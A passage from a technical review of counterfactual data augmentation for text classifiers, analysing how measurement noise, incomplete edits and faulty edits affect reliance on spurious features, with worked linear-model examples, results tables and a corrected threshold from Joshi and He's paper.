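A direct test would measure how the gain from edits changes with the amount of noise in the causal features. At each of several noise levels, researchers could train one classifier on the existing pairs of original and revised reviews (CAD) and another on the same number of unedited reviews, with the same share of rationales replaced in both sets. They would then compare the two classifiers on unaltered text from new sources. A parallel series would replace an equal number of non-rationales instead. With six noise levels and five repeats, each series would take 60 training runs for each type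 of classifier.

The running example predicts opposite results for the two series. The table shows how much CAD reduces the squared error when the model starts with s = 1 and the researchers add noise of variance 1 to one feature only in the training data.

| Noise added to training data | Gain if the spurious link vanishes | Gain if it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| In the causal feature | 0.17 | 0.58 |
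| In the spurious feature | 0.02 | 0.13 |

A gain that stayed the same as rationales became noisier would be strong evidence against the noise account. If edits help only because they add more varied wording, there is no obvious reason for the gain to grow in one series and shrink in the other. A growing gain would not prove that noise explains the original gain, because the anticausal model makes the same prediction. Proving it would also require an estimate of how noisy the features were before the test added noise.

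The noise levels need to be moderate. Once every rationale is random, the original and revised versions of a review differ only in their random words but have opposite labels, so a classifier trained on CAD can do no better than chance. With that much noise, the SVM trained on originals alone was also close to chance on Yelp, so the gain from CAD would nearly disappear.

As of 2026, no published study appears to have run this test, though several have come close. *Freeze then Train* varied the causal noise by flipping labels and measured how well other remedies worked. Two of them, JTT and CVaR-DRO, give extra weight to examples that the model gets wrong. On the harder background in Waterbirds, they were 1.7 and 0.7 points behind ordinary training when all labels were correct. With 10% of labels flipped, they were 9.0 and 9.8 points behind, because many of the examples they emphasised were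 mislabelled. The paper's own method, which preserves some features learned without labels, went from 0.5 points behind ordinary training to 4.8 points ahead. Noise can therefore increase or reduce a remedy's benefit, depending on how the remedy works.

A direct test would vary the variance of the causal features, but studies of counterfactual augmentation have varied other quantities. The simulations in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) draw causal and spurious features from normal distributions, much like the two-feature model with means and variances, but they vary the strength of the spurious link and the accuracy of the edits. Inaccurate edits did the most harm when the spurious link was strong, but reweighting the data worked better than augmentation only when the edits were very inaccurate. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025)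 also deals with noise in the edits, and its method improves the edits over repeated rounds.

Other work on noise and spurious features does not include counterfactual edits. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) sets the variances of the causal and spurious features equal in its simulations instead of varying their ratio. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) removes training examples instead of adding edited ones.

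The closest experiment is by Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* They trained 1,191 small networks on sequences of ten numbers. The label depended on a "strong" feature, such as whether the sequence contained two identical numbers in a row. The spurious, or "weak", feature was the presence of the number 2. The 200,000 initial sequences had both features or neither, and the researchers then added counterexamples with only one. Minimal edits to the strong feature would produce the same counterexamples. Removing it from a sequence with both features leaves only the weak one, and adding it to a sequence with neither gives only the strong one.

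Jha and colleagues varied how hard the strong feature was to detect instead of varying noise. When the strong feature was the presence of the number 1, the networks learned the right rule even if only one sequence had the weak feature alone for every 10,000 that had both. When it was a repeated number, including as many sequences with the weak feature alone as with both stopped the networks from using the weak feature but usually did not get them to use the strong one. They learned to use the strong feature only when the training data also included very many sequences with that feature alone.

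The counterexamples were therefore less effective when the causal feature was harder to detect. This need not contradict the second prediction, that noisier causal features bring larger gains, because a feature can be hard to detect without being noisy. The strong feature always determined the label, and networks trained specifically to detect it had error rates below 7.5%. In text, difficulty and noise may well occur together, since a classifier that struggles to recognise sarcasm has both a noisy measure of opinion and a feature that is hard to learn. The gain from edits could then rise at first as the causal features become noisier and fall once the classifier can no longer learn them.

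## Checking whether the edits cover every causal feature

In the linear models, complete edits never lower accuracy on a source where the spurious link is absent. Yet in language inference and question answering, models trained on CAD have often done no better than models trained only on the original data, and some have done worse. Joshi and He attribute this to incomplete edits, which change some causal features and leave others unchanged.

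### Two tests without a clear gain

Huang, Liu and Bowman used the inference edits that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had collected. They trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more text, on three sets of sentence pairs: 1,700 originals from SNLI, the same originals pooled with their edits (CAD, 8,300 pairs in all), and 8,300 unedited pairs. They drew the unedited set five times and repeated each round of training 20 times with varied settings. On MNLI, the new source, the median model trained on CAD beat the median model trained on the 1,700 originals but did no better than the median model trained on 8,300 unedited pairs.

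The CAD was also less varied, because an editor who changes two words of a sentence repeats the rest. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set of the same size. Any benefit from breaking spurious links therefore had to make up for a narrower range of text.

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, asked whether edits are good value for money. They took about 4,000 yes/no questions from BoolQ, a dataset where each answer comes from a passage. Workers changed up to four terms in a question to reverse its answer, and kept writing new versions until a trained RoBERTa had low confidence in its answer. This produced about 17,000 questions, including the originals.

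The researchers then compared training sets of equal cost. If an edit costs 60% as much as a new question, the price of 1,500 new questions buys about 2,140 questions in groups of four, each with one new question and three edits. The larger set gave accuracy 3 to 5 points higher. If edits cost as much as new questions, both sets have 1,500 questions, and they gave similar accuracy. The advantage therefore came mainly from the extra questions the money could buy. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and estimated $0.60 for a new one, but Joshi and He cite other research that found the two costs similar.

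One result in the paper's appendix is more favourable to edits. The full training sets were almost equal in size, with about 9,400 questions in BoolQ and 9,700 in the edited version. On yes/no questions from MultiRC, a new source, RoBERTa scored 70.3% after training on BoolQ and 76.5% after training on the edited version. On BoolQ itself, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 78.6%. The noise account predicts both the gain on the new source and the loss in-domain. However, the MultiRC test has only 260 questions, so the gain is about 16 questions and could be partly chance.

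### What happens to a causal feature that editors leave alone

Joshi and He illustrate the problem with a pair of sentences. The first says that two children are eating pizza, and the second says that the two children are eating something, so the second follows from the first. An editor can turn this into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If the editor changes only the verb, "two" appears once with each label, just as "horror" did in the film reviews. A classifier trained on many such pairs would learn to ignore numbers.

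The formal model is anticausal, with a label of +1 or −1 and features whose means follow the label. A feature's signal is its squared mean divided by its variance, which measures how informative the feature is about the label. The signals of separate features add up.

Joshi and He set the total signal of the causal features and that of the spurious features to 1 each. Editors change causal features that hold a share m of the causal signal. For example, if there are ten equally informative causal features and editors always change the same four, m is 0.4.

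In the pooled data, an unedited causal feature has zero covariance with the label and with the edited features, so a regression gives it no weight, as it does for a spurious feature. A regression on unedited data instead errs by using the spurious features along with all the causal ones.

Proposition 1 in the paper compares training on unedited data with training on incomplete edits, using a new source where the spurious link has vanished. The error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and those of an ideal model that uses every causal feature and nothing else. Training on unedited data gives an error of 1/6. According to the proposition, incomplete edits give a larger error whenever m is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

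### An error in the published threshold

The stated assumptions actually lead to a threshold of 0.5. To see why, let A be the sum of the edited causal features, each multiplied by its mean, and let B be the same sum for the unedited ones. The ideal model predicts (A + B)/2, and the model trained on incomplete edits predicts A/(1 + m). The average squared difference between them is:

E[(A + B)²]/4 + E[A²]/(1 + m)² − E[A(A + B)]/(1 + m)

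Here E stands for the average on the new source. The three averages are 2, m + m² and 2m, so the error is:

1/2 + m/(1 + m) − 2m/(1 + m) = (1 − m)/(2(1 + m))

This equals 1/6 when m is 0.5.

The proof in the paper's Appendix A has m as the last term instead of 2m/(1 + m). It treats the edited and unedited causal features as uncorrelated, which makes the average of AB zero. That is correct for the pooled training data, but on the new source both sets of features follow the label, so they are correlated. An earlier step of the proof includes this correlation.

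| Share of causal signal edited (m) | Error, corrected | Error, as published | Error without edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) supports the correction with a separate analysis. It measures how closely the direction of a classifier's weights matches the ideal direction, where 1 is a perfect match. For the signals that Joshi and He chose, its formulas give √m for edits that cover a fraction m of the causal signal and 1/√2 for unedited data, which are equal at m = 0.5. Joshi and He's qualitative conclusion still holds, but in this example edits can miss up to half of the causal signal before they do harm.

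### How noise changes the threshold

The threshold for m depends on how much signal the causal and spurious features carry. If the causal features carry a total signal of C and the spurious features a total of S, incomplete edits raise accuracy on a source without the spurious link when m is greater than C/(C + S). When C and S are equal, the threshold is again 0.5.

Measurement noise lowers C because it adds to the variance of the causal features. Noise as large as their natural variation halves C. The next table gives the percent accuracy on the new source when S is 1 and the edits cover 60% of the causal signal.

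| Causal signal (C) | Original-only | Incomplete edits | Complete edits | Share that edits must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 76.0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 84.1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 92.1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 97.7 | 0.80 |

As the causal features become clearer, the gain from complete edits shrinks from 10.2 points to 1.4 but never becomes a loss, while the gain from incomplete edits falls from 5.0 points to a loss of 2.4. Incomplete edits can therefore help a model that represents the causal features poorly and harm one that represents them well.

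A gain on a new source shows only that the edits covered enough of the causal signal to help, and they may have missed much of it. Less coverage is enough if the spurious link reverses. At C = 1, the baseline is then no better than guessing, so editing any of the causal features would help.

### Which omissions matter

An editor does not have to change every causal feature in every text. If editors change a causal feature in a share p of the pairs, it keeps a share p of its original covariance with the label in the pooled data, while a spurious feature that nobody edits keeps none. Different editors can therefore make up for one another's omissions, so the small overlap between two workers' revisions of the same film review, about a quarter of the changed positions, is less worrying than it looks. The harm comes from causal features that almost no editor changes, because they lose nearly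 all of their covariance with the label.

Joshi and He used grammar-based rules to sort the edits in the inference data into six kinds. Changes to number words and other quantifiers made up about 5% of the examples, changes to negation made up about 3%, and phrase replacements made up 40%.

In the causal setting, an unedited feature might also keep its weight in a regression for another reason. Suppose the label is the sum of two independent causal features, x_a and x_b, each with a variance of 1. To reverse the label's sign by changing only x_a, an editor must replace it with −x_a − 2x_b. The covariance of x_b with the label is then zero in the pooled data, but the label is still the sum of the two features in every example, so a regression without measurement noise keeps both weights at 1. If x_a is measured with noise that has a variance of 1, the weight on x_b is 0.67, compared with 1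 in the unedited data.

In Joshi and He's model, the size of an edit does not depend on the features left unedited. This omission probably matters more for film reviews than for natural language inference. An editor who leaves some praise in a review has to add criticism strong enough to outweigh it, whereas one contradictory detail is enough to make two sentences conflict. This difference could partly explain why CAD has helped more consistently with sentiment. Fan and colleagues suggest instead that sentiment depends on fewer causal features, so editors catch most of them.

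### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He tested their explanation by training RoBERTa on 700 original SNLI pairs and 700 edits of one kind. The baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. Each test set contained originals and edits of one kind, which could be a kind the model had not seen in training.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The first figure in each cell is the average of five runs on one sample of training data, and the second is the average over five different samples.

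| Edits in the test set | Test examples | Unedited baseline | Trained on insertions | Trained on word replacements | Trained on phrase replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 376 | 74.9 / 71.4 | 79.3 / 79.0 | 68.6 / 74.0 | 76.4 / 76.6 |
| Word replacements | 406 | 75.2 / 75.1 | 67.8 / 71.1 | 79.7 / 81.8 | 77.1 / 77.2 |
| Phrase replacements | 640 | 76.8 / 73.8 | 70.5 / 71.7 | 71.5 / 74.9 | 75.3 / 75.4 |
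| Quantifiers | 206 | 74.4 / 69.1 | 66.3 / 68.2 | 69.9 / 72.4 | 71.3 / 70.8 |
| Negation | 80 | 69.3 / 66.8 | 55.0 / 57.8 | 66.0 / 68.8 | 66.8 / 67.3 |
| Deletions | 250 | 65.8 / 63.6 | 69.8 / 68.8 | 61.8 / 67.0 | 70.2 / 70.4 |

The largest drop in accuracy, from a baseline of 69.25% to 55.0%, came from training on insertions and testing on negation. The negation test set has only 80 examples, so the difference is about 11 examples. The same model's drops of 7.3 points on word replacements and 6.2 on phrase replacements are more reliable because those test sets are much larger.

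The choice of training sample made a large difference. The model trained on word replacements did worse than the baseline on all five other kinds of edit in the single sample, but better on all five when the results were averaged over five samples. In the averaged results, only the model trained on insertions still lost accuracy on most of the kinds of edit it had not been trained on. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower claim that some kinds of edit can make a model worse at using other causal features.

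Adding unedited text removed most of the harm. When edited examples made up a tenth of the 7,000 training examples, the model trained with insertions scored 77.25% on negation, the same as the baseline. The linear model predicts this, because a small share of edited examples only slightly weakens the link between an unedited feature and the label. It also predicts that the spurious features keep most of their weight.

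Joshi and He ran a similar test on BoolQ, with 683 edits of one kind among 9,427 questions. Training on the edits raised accuracy in ten of twelve comparisons on kinds of edit absent from training. Accuracy fell in the other two, by 2.6 and 2.2 points, both after training on negation edits.

They then varied the number of kinds of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added one kind at a time, starting with insertions. This fits their explanation, but insertions were the worst kind to train on alone, so replacing some of them with almost anything else might have helped. Adding the kinds in several orders would have distinguished between the two possibilities.

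Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, obtained a partly different result with questions written by a language model. Some changed the subject of the original question, such as a football club, and others changed what was asked about it, such as who the captain was. The researchers measured how often a model that had answered the original correctly also answered the changed version correctly.

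Training only on changes of subject raised this figure from 52.9% to 59.6% for changes in what was asked. Training only on changes in what was asked raised it from 64.7% to 73.3% for changes of subject. Each kind of edit therefore helped with the other, although the augmented models also had 52,000 more training examples than the baseline.

The results on question pairs from other datasets are closer to those of Joshi and He. Training on changes of subject alone lowered the score from 63.2% to 58.8% on one set and from 44.9% to 40.5% on another. A mixture of changes raised both scores, to 64.5% and 48.9%, but it contained 90,000 additional examples. Paranjape and colleagues therefore provide some support for varied edits, but they don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more data.

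### More data and better pretraining

Joshi and He also compared CAD with equal amounts of unedited SNLI data as the training set grew. On MNLI, the unedited data overtook CAD at about 2,000 examples. The result also depended on the pretrained model. With BERT, CAD scored 60.2% and the baseline 59.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With RoBERTa, CAD scored 70.0% and the baseline 73.8%.

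If more examples or better pretraining make the causal features less noisy, the noise account can explain why the gain from augmentation shrinks. But it cannot explain why augmentation would hurt performance on a source where the spurious link no longer holds.

As in the noise-injection test, however, the spurious links in SNLI may still hold in MNLI. If so, even edits that cover every causal feature would do harm, as they do in-domain. But that harm should shrink as the causal features become clearer, and here the loss appeared with the better pretrained model. Incomplete edits explain the change from a gain to a loss more easily, since leaving out some causal features hurts a model more when those features are clearer.

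Other studies make the size of the loss uncertain. Huang, Liu and Bowman also used RoBERTa and found no clear difference between CAD and the same amount of unedited data. Fan and colleagues found that CAD generally did better than equal amounts of unedited data, except with the BiLSTM on inference. Results for the same edits and a similar model range from a loss to a gain. The choice of sample greatly affected Joshi and He's other results, so the experiment that found the 3.8-point loss needs repeating on several samples.

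### Shortcuts that the edits strengthen

Pooling balances only the words that editors leave unchanged. Suppose editors turn 100 entailments into contradictions and add "not" to 30 of them. "Not" then occurs in 30 contradictions and no entailments, so it strongly predicts contradiction.

Joshi and He found this pattern in the inference data. Contradictions were already the largest group among original pairs whose second sentence contained a negation word, and CAD increased their share. They then tested RoBERTa on MNLI pairs to which other researchers had added the phrase "and false is not true", which leaves the correct label unchanged. CAD scored 49.6% and the baseline 57.5%. On ordinary MNLI pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%.

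Huang, Liu and Bowman had found the same weakness with the added phrase. Their models trained on CAD, which adds the edits to the 1,700 originals, did worse than those trained on the originals alone. This is stronger evidence than the comparison at equal size, because a shortage of varied text cannot explain it.

CAD also strengthened the link between entailment and word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first. The effect on accuracy is unclear because models scored below 10% on a set of difficult pairs with high overlap but no entailment, with or without the edits, which left little room for a difference.

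The noise account does not cover these shortcuts, because it assumes that an edit changes a causal feature without creating a new misleading link. The shortcuts could explain part of the loss on MNLI, so causal features that editors missed may not account for all of it.

### Attempts to recover the missing features

In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the training method instead of the edits. They point out that an unedited feature pushes a classifier's score in the same direction for both versions of a text, so ordinary training can separate them more easily by increasing the weights on the edited features. Their method adds a penalty that also compares each text with unrelated texts of the opposite label, which differ in many more features. It beat the alternatives on three of four new sources for both sentiment and inference, with each of four pretrained models.

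Fan and colleagues added two other penalties, which raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on new sources by 1.4 points for sentiment and 1.7 for inference. They also examined errors on short film reviews and found that models trained on CAD had trouble with complex sentences, such as those in which "but" reverses an earlier criticism. Editors tend to change words and leave sentence structure alone, so sentence structure is plausibly a causal feature that the edits neglect. The evidence is a count of errors and five chosen examples.

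Gains from such methods do not prove that the models recovered only causal features. In the linear model, unedited causal features and spurious features look alike in the edited pairs, so a method that restores one will tend to restore the other. Restoring a little of both can still improve accuracy. When the causal and spurious signals are equal and half of the causal signal is edited, training on CAD and training on unedited data each give 76% accuracy on data where the spurious features no longer predict the label. A classifier that gives the unedited causal features and the spurious features a third of their original weight scores 79%.

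Other researchers have tried to widen the range of edits. *CORE* (2022) retrieves text related to each example and gives it to a language model to use in the edit, which produced kinds of change that earlier methods had not. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance, and then to improve or worsen answers along one quality at a time. Reward models trained on these edits scored up to 5.4 points higher on RewardBench, a test of how well they pick the better of two answers. The training data also included pairs of answers matched with an irrelevant question and labelled as ties, so the total gain does not measure the value of covering more qualities.

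Current language models do not automatically produce varied edits. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* used Qwen2.5, Gemma3 and Llama3.3 to write edits in six languages, and found that the models often just added a negation. Adding the edits to multilingual training data raised a smaller model's accuracy on English inference from 72.2% to 73.5–74.6%, but lowered it on Swahili from 59.0% to 55.2–57.7%. The experiment did not compare narrower and more varied sets of edits, so it does not show how much of the drop in Swahili accuracy came from the lack of variety.

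No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the number of edit types at a fixed training size with current models. Such a test would need to use several samples of training data and add the edit types in several orders. It would also need data from a new source where, unlike in MNLI, the spurious links are known not to hold.

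## Checking for edits that change the wrong thing

Research on counterfactual augmentation deals with two kinds of noise. The noise account is about measurement noise, which affects the features. Edit error is a mistake in the edited copy, such as a review that still sounds favourable under a negative label. Edit errors limit how much of the problem caused by measurement noise the edits can solve. An edit can be incomplete, change a spurious feature, or change nothing that matters.

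### What each mistake does to the weights

Suppose an editor turns a harsh review into a favourable one and also changes "horror" to "romantic". In the running example, this edit turns (x₁, x₂, y) into (−x₁, −x₂, −y). The product of x₂ and y does not change, so their covariance stays at 1, as does the covariance between x₁ and x₂. If every edit does this, romance still goes with praise in the edited copies, and the pooled data give the same weights as the originals, 0.6 and 0.2 at s = 1.

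If a share r of the edits change both features and the rest leave x₂ unchanged, both covariances in the pool equal r. At s = 1, the weights are (4 − r²)/(6 − r²) and r/(6 − r²). With r = 0.5, the spurious weight is 0.09, a little under half its original value.

Attaching the opposite label without changing the opinion is worse. An editor might change only the genre word, or nothing relevant, leaving a review full of praise labeled negative. The table shows the results at s = 1 when one edit in five goes wrong in this way and the others are complete.

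| What the faulty edits change | Causal weight | Spurious weight | Error if the link vanishes | Error if it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty edits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both features | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Neither feature | 0.54 | −0.05 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Spurious feature only | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Original-only baseline | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Edits that change only the spurious feature do the most damage, because the genre then follows the label while the opinion does not. If a share α of the edits do this, the causal weight is 2(1 − α)/(2 + s) and the spurious weight is α/2. The spurious weight does not depend on s, so these edits make a model rely on genre even when the opinion feature has no noise.

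The amount of measurement noise affects how many such mistakes are tolerable. For a classifier that uses only the sign of the prediction, the ratio of the two weights matters. CAD has a worse ratio than the originals once α exceeds 13% at s = 0.25, 31% at s = 1 and 44% at s = 3. Without measurement noise, any such mistake does harm, because the original weights were already correct.

### Automatic sentiment flips

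Kaushik and colleagues tried replacing human editors with style-transfer programs from four papers, by Hu, Li, Sudhakar, Madaan and their colleagues. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the four classifiers. Its first row, from the noise-injection experiment, gives their accuracy when trained on the original examples alone.

| Training data | SVM: Amazon | SVM: Twitter | SVM: Yelp | BERT: Amazon | BERT: Twitter | BERT: Yelp |
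|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 73.2 | 62.5 | 79.9 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| Originals and Hu flips | 66.4 | 60.9 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 84.7 |
| Originals and Li flips | 62.9 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 77.1 |
| Originals and Sudhakar flips | 64.0 | 59.4 | 69.4 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 84.5 |
| Originals and Madaan flips | 74.3 | 62.8 | 81.3 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| Original-only baseline (3,400) | 74.5 | 63.1 | 81.9 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |
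| CAD (3,400) | 79.3 | 66.8 | 85.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |

The automatic flips beat the original-only baseline in 8 of 48 comparisons across all four classifiers and three sources. Kaushik and colleagues write that such data "often give better out-of-domain performance" than originals alone, but their conclusion claims an improvement only "in some cases", which is closer to the figures.

Even the eight exceptions are weak. Six are on Twitter, where the baselines for BERT and the BiLSTM were suspiciously low. The BiLSTM beat its 50.7% baseline with each of the four programs, but its best score, 56.6%, was below the 59.3% it reached with 1,707 originals. BERT's two gains on Twitter are more convincing, since its scores of 79.2% and 79.3% also exceed its score with the 1,707 originals. Its two gains on Yelp are only 0.4 and 0.2 points.

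For three of the four programs, adding the edited copies to the 1,707 originals made the SVM do worse on every new source. In the linear model, flips that change genre along with sentiment leave the weights unchanged, so they could not cause this drop. More likely, many copies kept their original sentiment under the opposite label, or the programs damaged the text in some other way.

The procedure makes both problems plausible. The researchers passed each review through the programs one sentence at a time, cut each sentence off after 30 words or word pieces, and joined the results. A sentence such as "The story takes place in a haunted hotel" has no sentiment to reverse, so a program can only leave it alone or change something irrelevant. The program by Li and colleagues chooses which phrases to replace based on how much more common they are in one class than in the other. This measure cannot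 distinguish an opinion from a genre phrase that is equally skewed toward one class.

The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that automatic rewriting may overlook spurious correlations and introduce new ones. The comparison by Kaushik and colleagues does not show how often each mistake occurred. Its result is consistent with the noise explanation, but also with any other explanation in which edits break a spurious correlation.

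### Why nonsense can do less harm

The error analysis in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* uses beer reviews labeled with the reviewer's opinion of the smell. Opinions of the taste are a spurious feature, because people who like a beer's smell usually like its taste too. One invented review reads: "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." A program has to find the sentence about smell and replace it with a negative one.

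Suppose the program picks the second sentence by mistake. It might write "It tastes terrible", which leaves the good smell in a review labeled negative and makes taste change with the label. Or it might write "It smells terrible", so that the beer smells both great and terrible in the same review.

In the paper's model, the contradictory review does half as much damage. The first mistake removes the whole link between smell and the label in that pair of reviews, but leaves the link between taste and the label intact. With the second, the copy contains no opinion on taste, so it cannot support the link between taste and the label. The copy also contains a smell sentence that fits the new label. As a result, each feature keeps half of its link.

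The paper counts augmentation as a success if taste loses more information about the label than smell does. Suppose smell agrees with the label in 90% of reviews and taste in 85%, as in one of the paper's examples. Augmentation can still succeed if the program picks the wrong sentence in up to about 37% of reviews and then rewrites the taste, or in up to about 74% if it always inserts a sentence about smell. If smell agrees with the label in 95% of reviews, these limits fall to about 26% and 52%, because a more informative causal feature has more information to lose, as in the running example.

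The method uses this result by taking replacement sentences from other reviews that the classifier labelled correctly and with high confidence, since these sentences are likely to be about smell even when the sentence they replace is not. It then trains a new model on the pooled data, uses that model to pick sentences again, and repeats. In theory, the error rate falls with each round if it starts below a threshold, but if it starts above, the process moves towards picking sentences about taste every time.

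On real beer reviews, human annotators had marked 56.0% of the sentences the method first picked as being about smell. That share rose to 77.8% after one round and 93.6% after the last. For hotel cleanliness, the share began at 55.8% and ended at 56.0%. These figures measure how well the method finds the right sentence, not accuracy on a new source, so they support the analysis of edit error but don't test the noise account.

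### Changing the spurious feature and keeping the label

Edits that change the genre and keep the opinion and label lead to the same weights as complete CAD edits, but mistakes have different effects. An edit that changes nothing just duplicates a correctly labelled review. The worst mistake is to change only the opinion, which leaves a harsh review with a positive label. If one edit in five makes this mistake, the weights are 0.53 and 0.10, the same as when one CAD edit in five changes only the genre.

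*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* applies this approach to hospital notes. The label is a patient's condition, and the spurious feature is the caregiver's writing style, which correlates with the condition because hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain staff. A language model rewrites each note as another caregiver might have written it. But if that caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure, the model may treat blood pressure readings as part of the style and add false ones, which changes the causal feature. To prevent this, the researchers match patients with similar medications and laboratory results before estimating the difference in style.

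They also prove an upper limit on the error rate when caregiver and condition are unrelated. The limit is the sum of four terms:

- the error rate on the augmented training data;
- a sampling term that shrinks as the number of notes grows;
- the average distance between the edited notes and the notes that the other caregivers would really have written;
- a penalty for any difference between the best classifier for the edited notes and the best one for real notes, which disappears as the edits improve.

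The corresponding limit for reweighting the original notes does not depend on edit error, but it grows as the spurious link gets stronger. Editing therefore has the greatest advantage over reweighting when the link is strong and the edits are accurate.

In a test with restaurant reviews, the researchers selected the training data so that food mentions had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. A language model then rewrote reviews to mention food more or less, guided by real reviews with similar ratings. These edits raised accuracy from 64% to 75% on data where the correlation had changed, compared with 68% for reweighting. Asking the language model for more examples without this guidance lowered accuracy to 62%. On the original version of the data, the guided edits lowered accuracy by one point and the unguided examples lowered it by five.

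The designer has to know which feature is spurious, which was easy here because the researchers had created its link to the label themselves. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) used both kinds of edit on images. One changed the region that human annotators had marked as responsible for the label, so that the label no longer applied. The other changed the rest of the image and kept the label. The resulting classifiers were more accurate than those from earlier methods when the spurious correlations no longer held.

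### Pairs that should share a prediction

*From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data* (Bai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses examples that differ only in a spurious feature to constrain the classifier, not just to enlarge the training set. The two inputs in an invariant pair, such as X-rays of one patient from two machines, should receive the same prediction. The paper's method, Noisy Counterfactual Matching, minimises the ordinary training error while requiring the predictions for each pair to match. CAD pairs would be unsuitable because their two members should receive opposite predictions.

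For a linear model, the condition is simple. If the members of a pair differ by d₁ in the causal feature and d₂ in the spurious one, the weights must satisfy:

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ = 0

In a perfect pair, d₁ is zero, so w₂ must also be zero. One such pair is therefore enough to produce the weights that complete CAD edits give in the running example, which are 0.67 and 0 at s = 1. With several spurious features, each perfect pair can remove one more of them.

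Small mistakes in a pair matter little. If an edit changes genre by 2 and opinion by 0.2, the spurious weight becomes −0.07, and the error on a source without the spurious link stays at 0.67. But an edit that changes both by the same amount forces the weights to be equal and opposite, which makes the model discard most of its information about the opinion. The error then rises to 1.11, well above the baseline's 0.72.

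Bai and colleagues prove that, for linear causal models, the error on a new source is at most the in-domain error plus a term that depends on the quality and diversity of the pairs. This bound holds however strongly the spurious features shift, provided nothing else about the relationship changes. In a later version, where they call the method GRIT, they estimate the main directions in which the pairs differ and remove only those. Part of the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving that part takes four times as many pairs. This requires the mistakes in the pairs to be random, so that they average out. More pairs would not help if every change of genre also made the review a little harsher.

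The GRIT experiments used images, for which the researchers could build nearly perfect pairs. In one dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts the label in training but misleads in testing. Adding 256 pairs that showed the same digit in both colours raised accuracy from 17.0% to 67.9%.

Another dataset contained photographs of cars with two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car. With 256 pairs that varied only the background, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 88.5% when the background was misleading, but fell from 76.0% to 68.4% when the object was misleading. The classifier had apparently shifted some of its reliance from the background to the object. With an even mixture of pairs that varied the background and pairs that varied the object, accuracy was 79.1% when the background was misleading and 85.1% when the object was.

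These gains provide little evidence about measurement noise. The condition removes weight from a spurious feature regardless of how that weight arose, so the method would also work on a model whose causal features were all measured without error.

### Edits written by language models

Current language models write far more fluent edits than the style-transfer programs did, but they can make the same mistakes. *iFlip* (2026) compares single attempts by language models with a method that repeatedly revises each edit in response to feedback. Averaged over its experiments, repeated revision flipped the label about twice as often as single attempts did (a 98.4% increase). The more reliable flips also required more changes to the text, which gives an edit more chances to alter a spurious feature. In the running example, the extra changes are worthwhile as long as the opinion changes too, because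 failed flips do more harm than extra changes to the genre when the spurious link has vanished.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* uses several language models to judge whether each edit is natural and accurate, and the researchers checked the validation examples by hand. These checks should catch many edits that fail to change the label as intended. They are less suited to finding a spurious feature that changes along with the label, because each edit can look fine alone and the pattern appears only across many pairs.

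Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their work on reward models. When a language model improves an answer's accuracy, it may also change an irrelevant attribute, such as length. To counter this, they match pairs of answers with an irrelevant question and label them as ties. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the reward model should learn to ignore any irrelevant differences that remain between them.

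Some methods judge an edit by whether it changes a classifier's prediction, which is a poor test by itself. If the classifier relies on "horror", replacing that word may be enough to change the prediction, and that edit is the most harmful mistake in the running example. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem with photographs of birds in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*. They altered images until a classifier gave a chosen label, then trained new classifiers on the altered images with those labels. With barely visible alterations, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was between 56.6% and 63.0%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary training. It rose to 76.1% when the method also required the altered image to resemble real images of the chosen class.

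Counting words can show whether text edits have changed a spurious feature. When the original reviews are pooled with their edited versions, which have the opposite label, any word the editors left alone is equally common in positive and negative reviews. If "horror" is still more common in negative reviews, some of the edits must have added or removed it.

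## Ruling out other reasons for relying on spurious features

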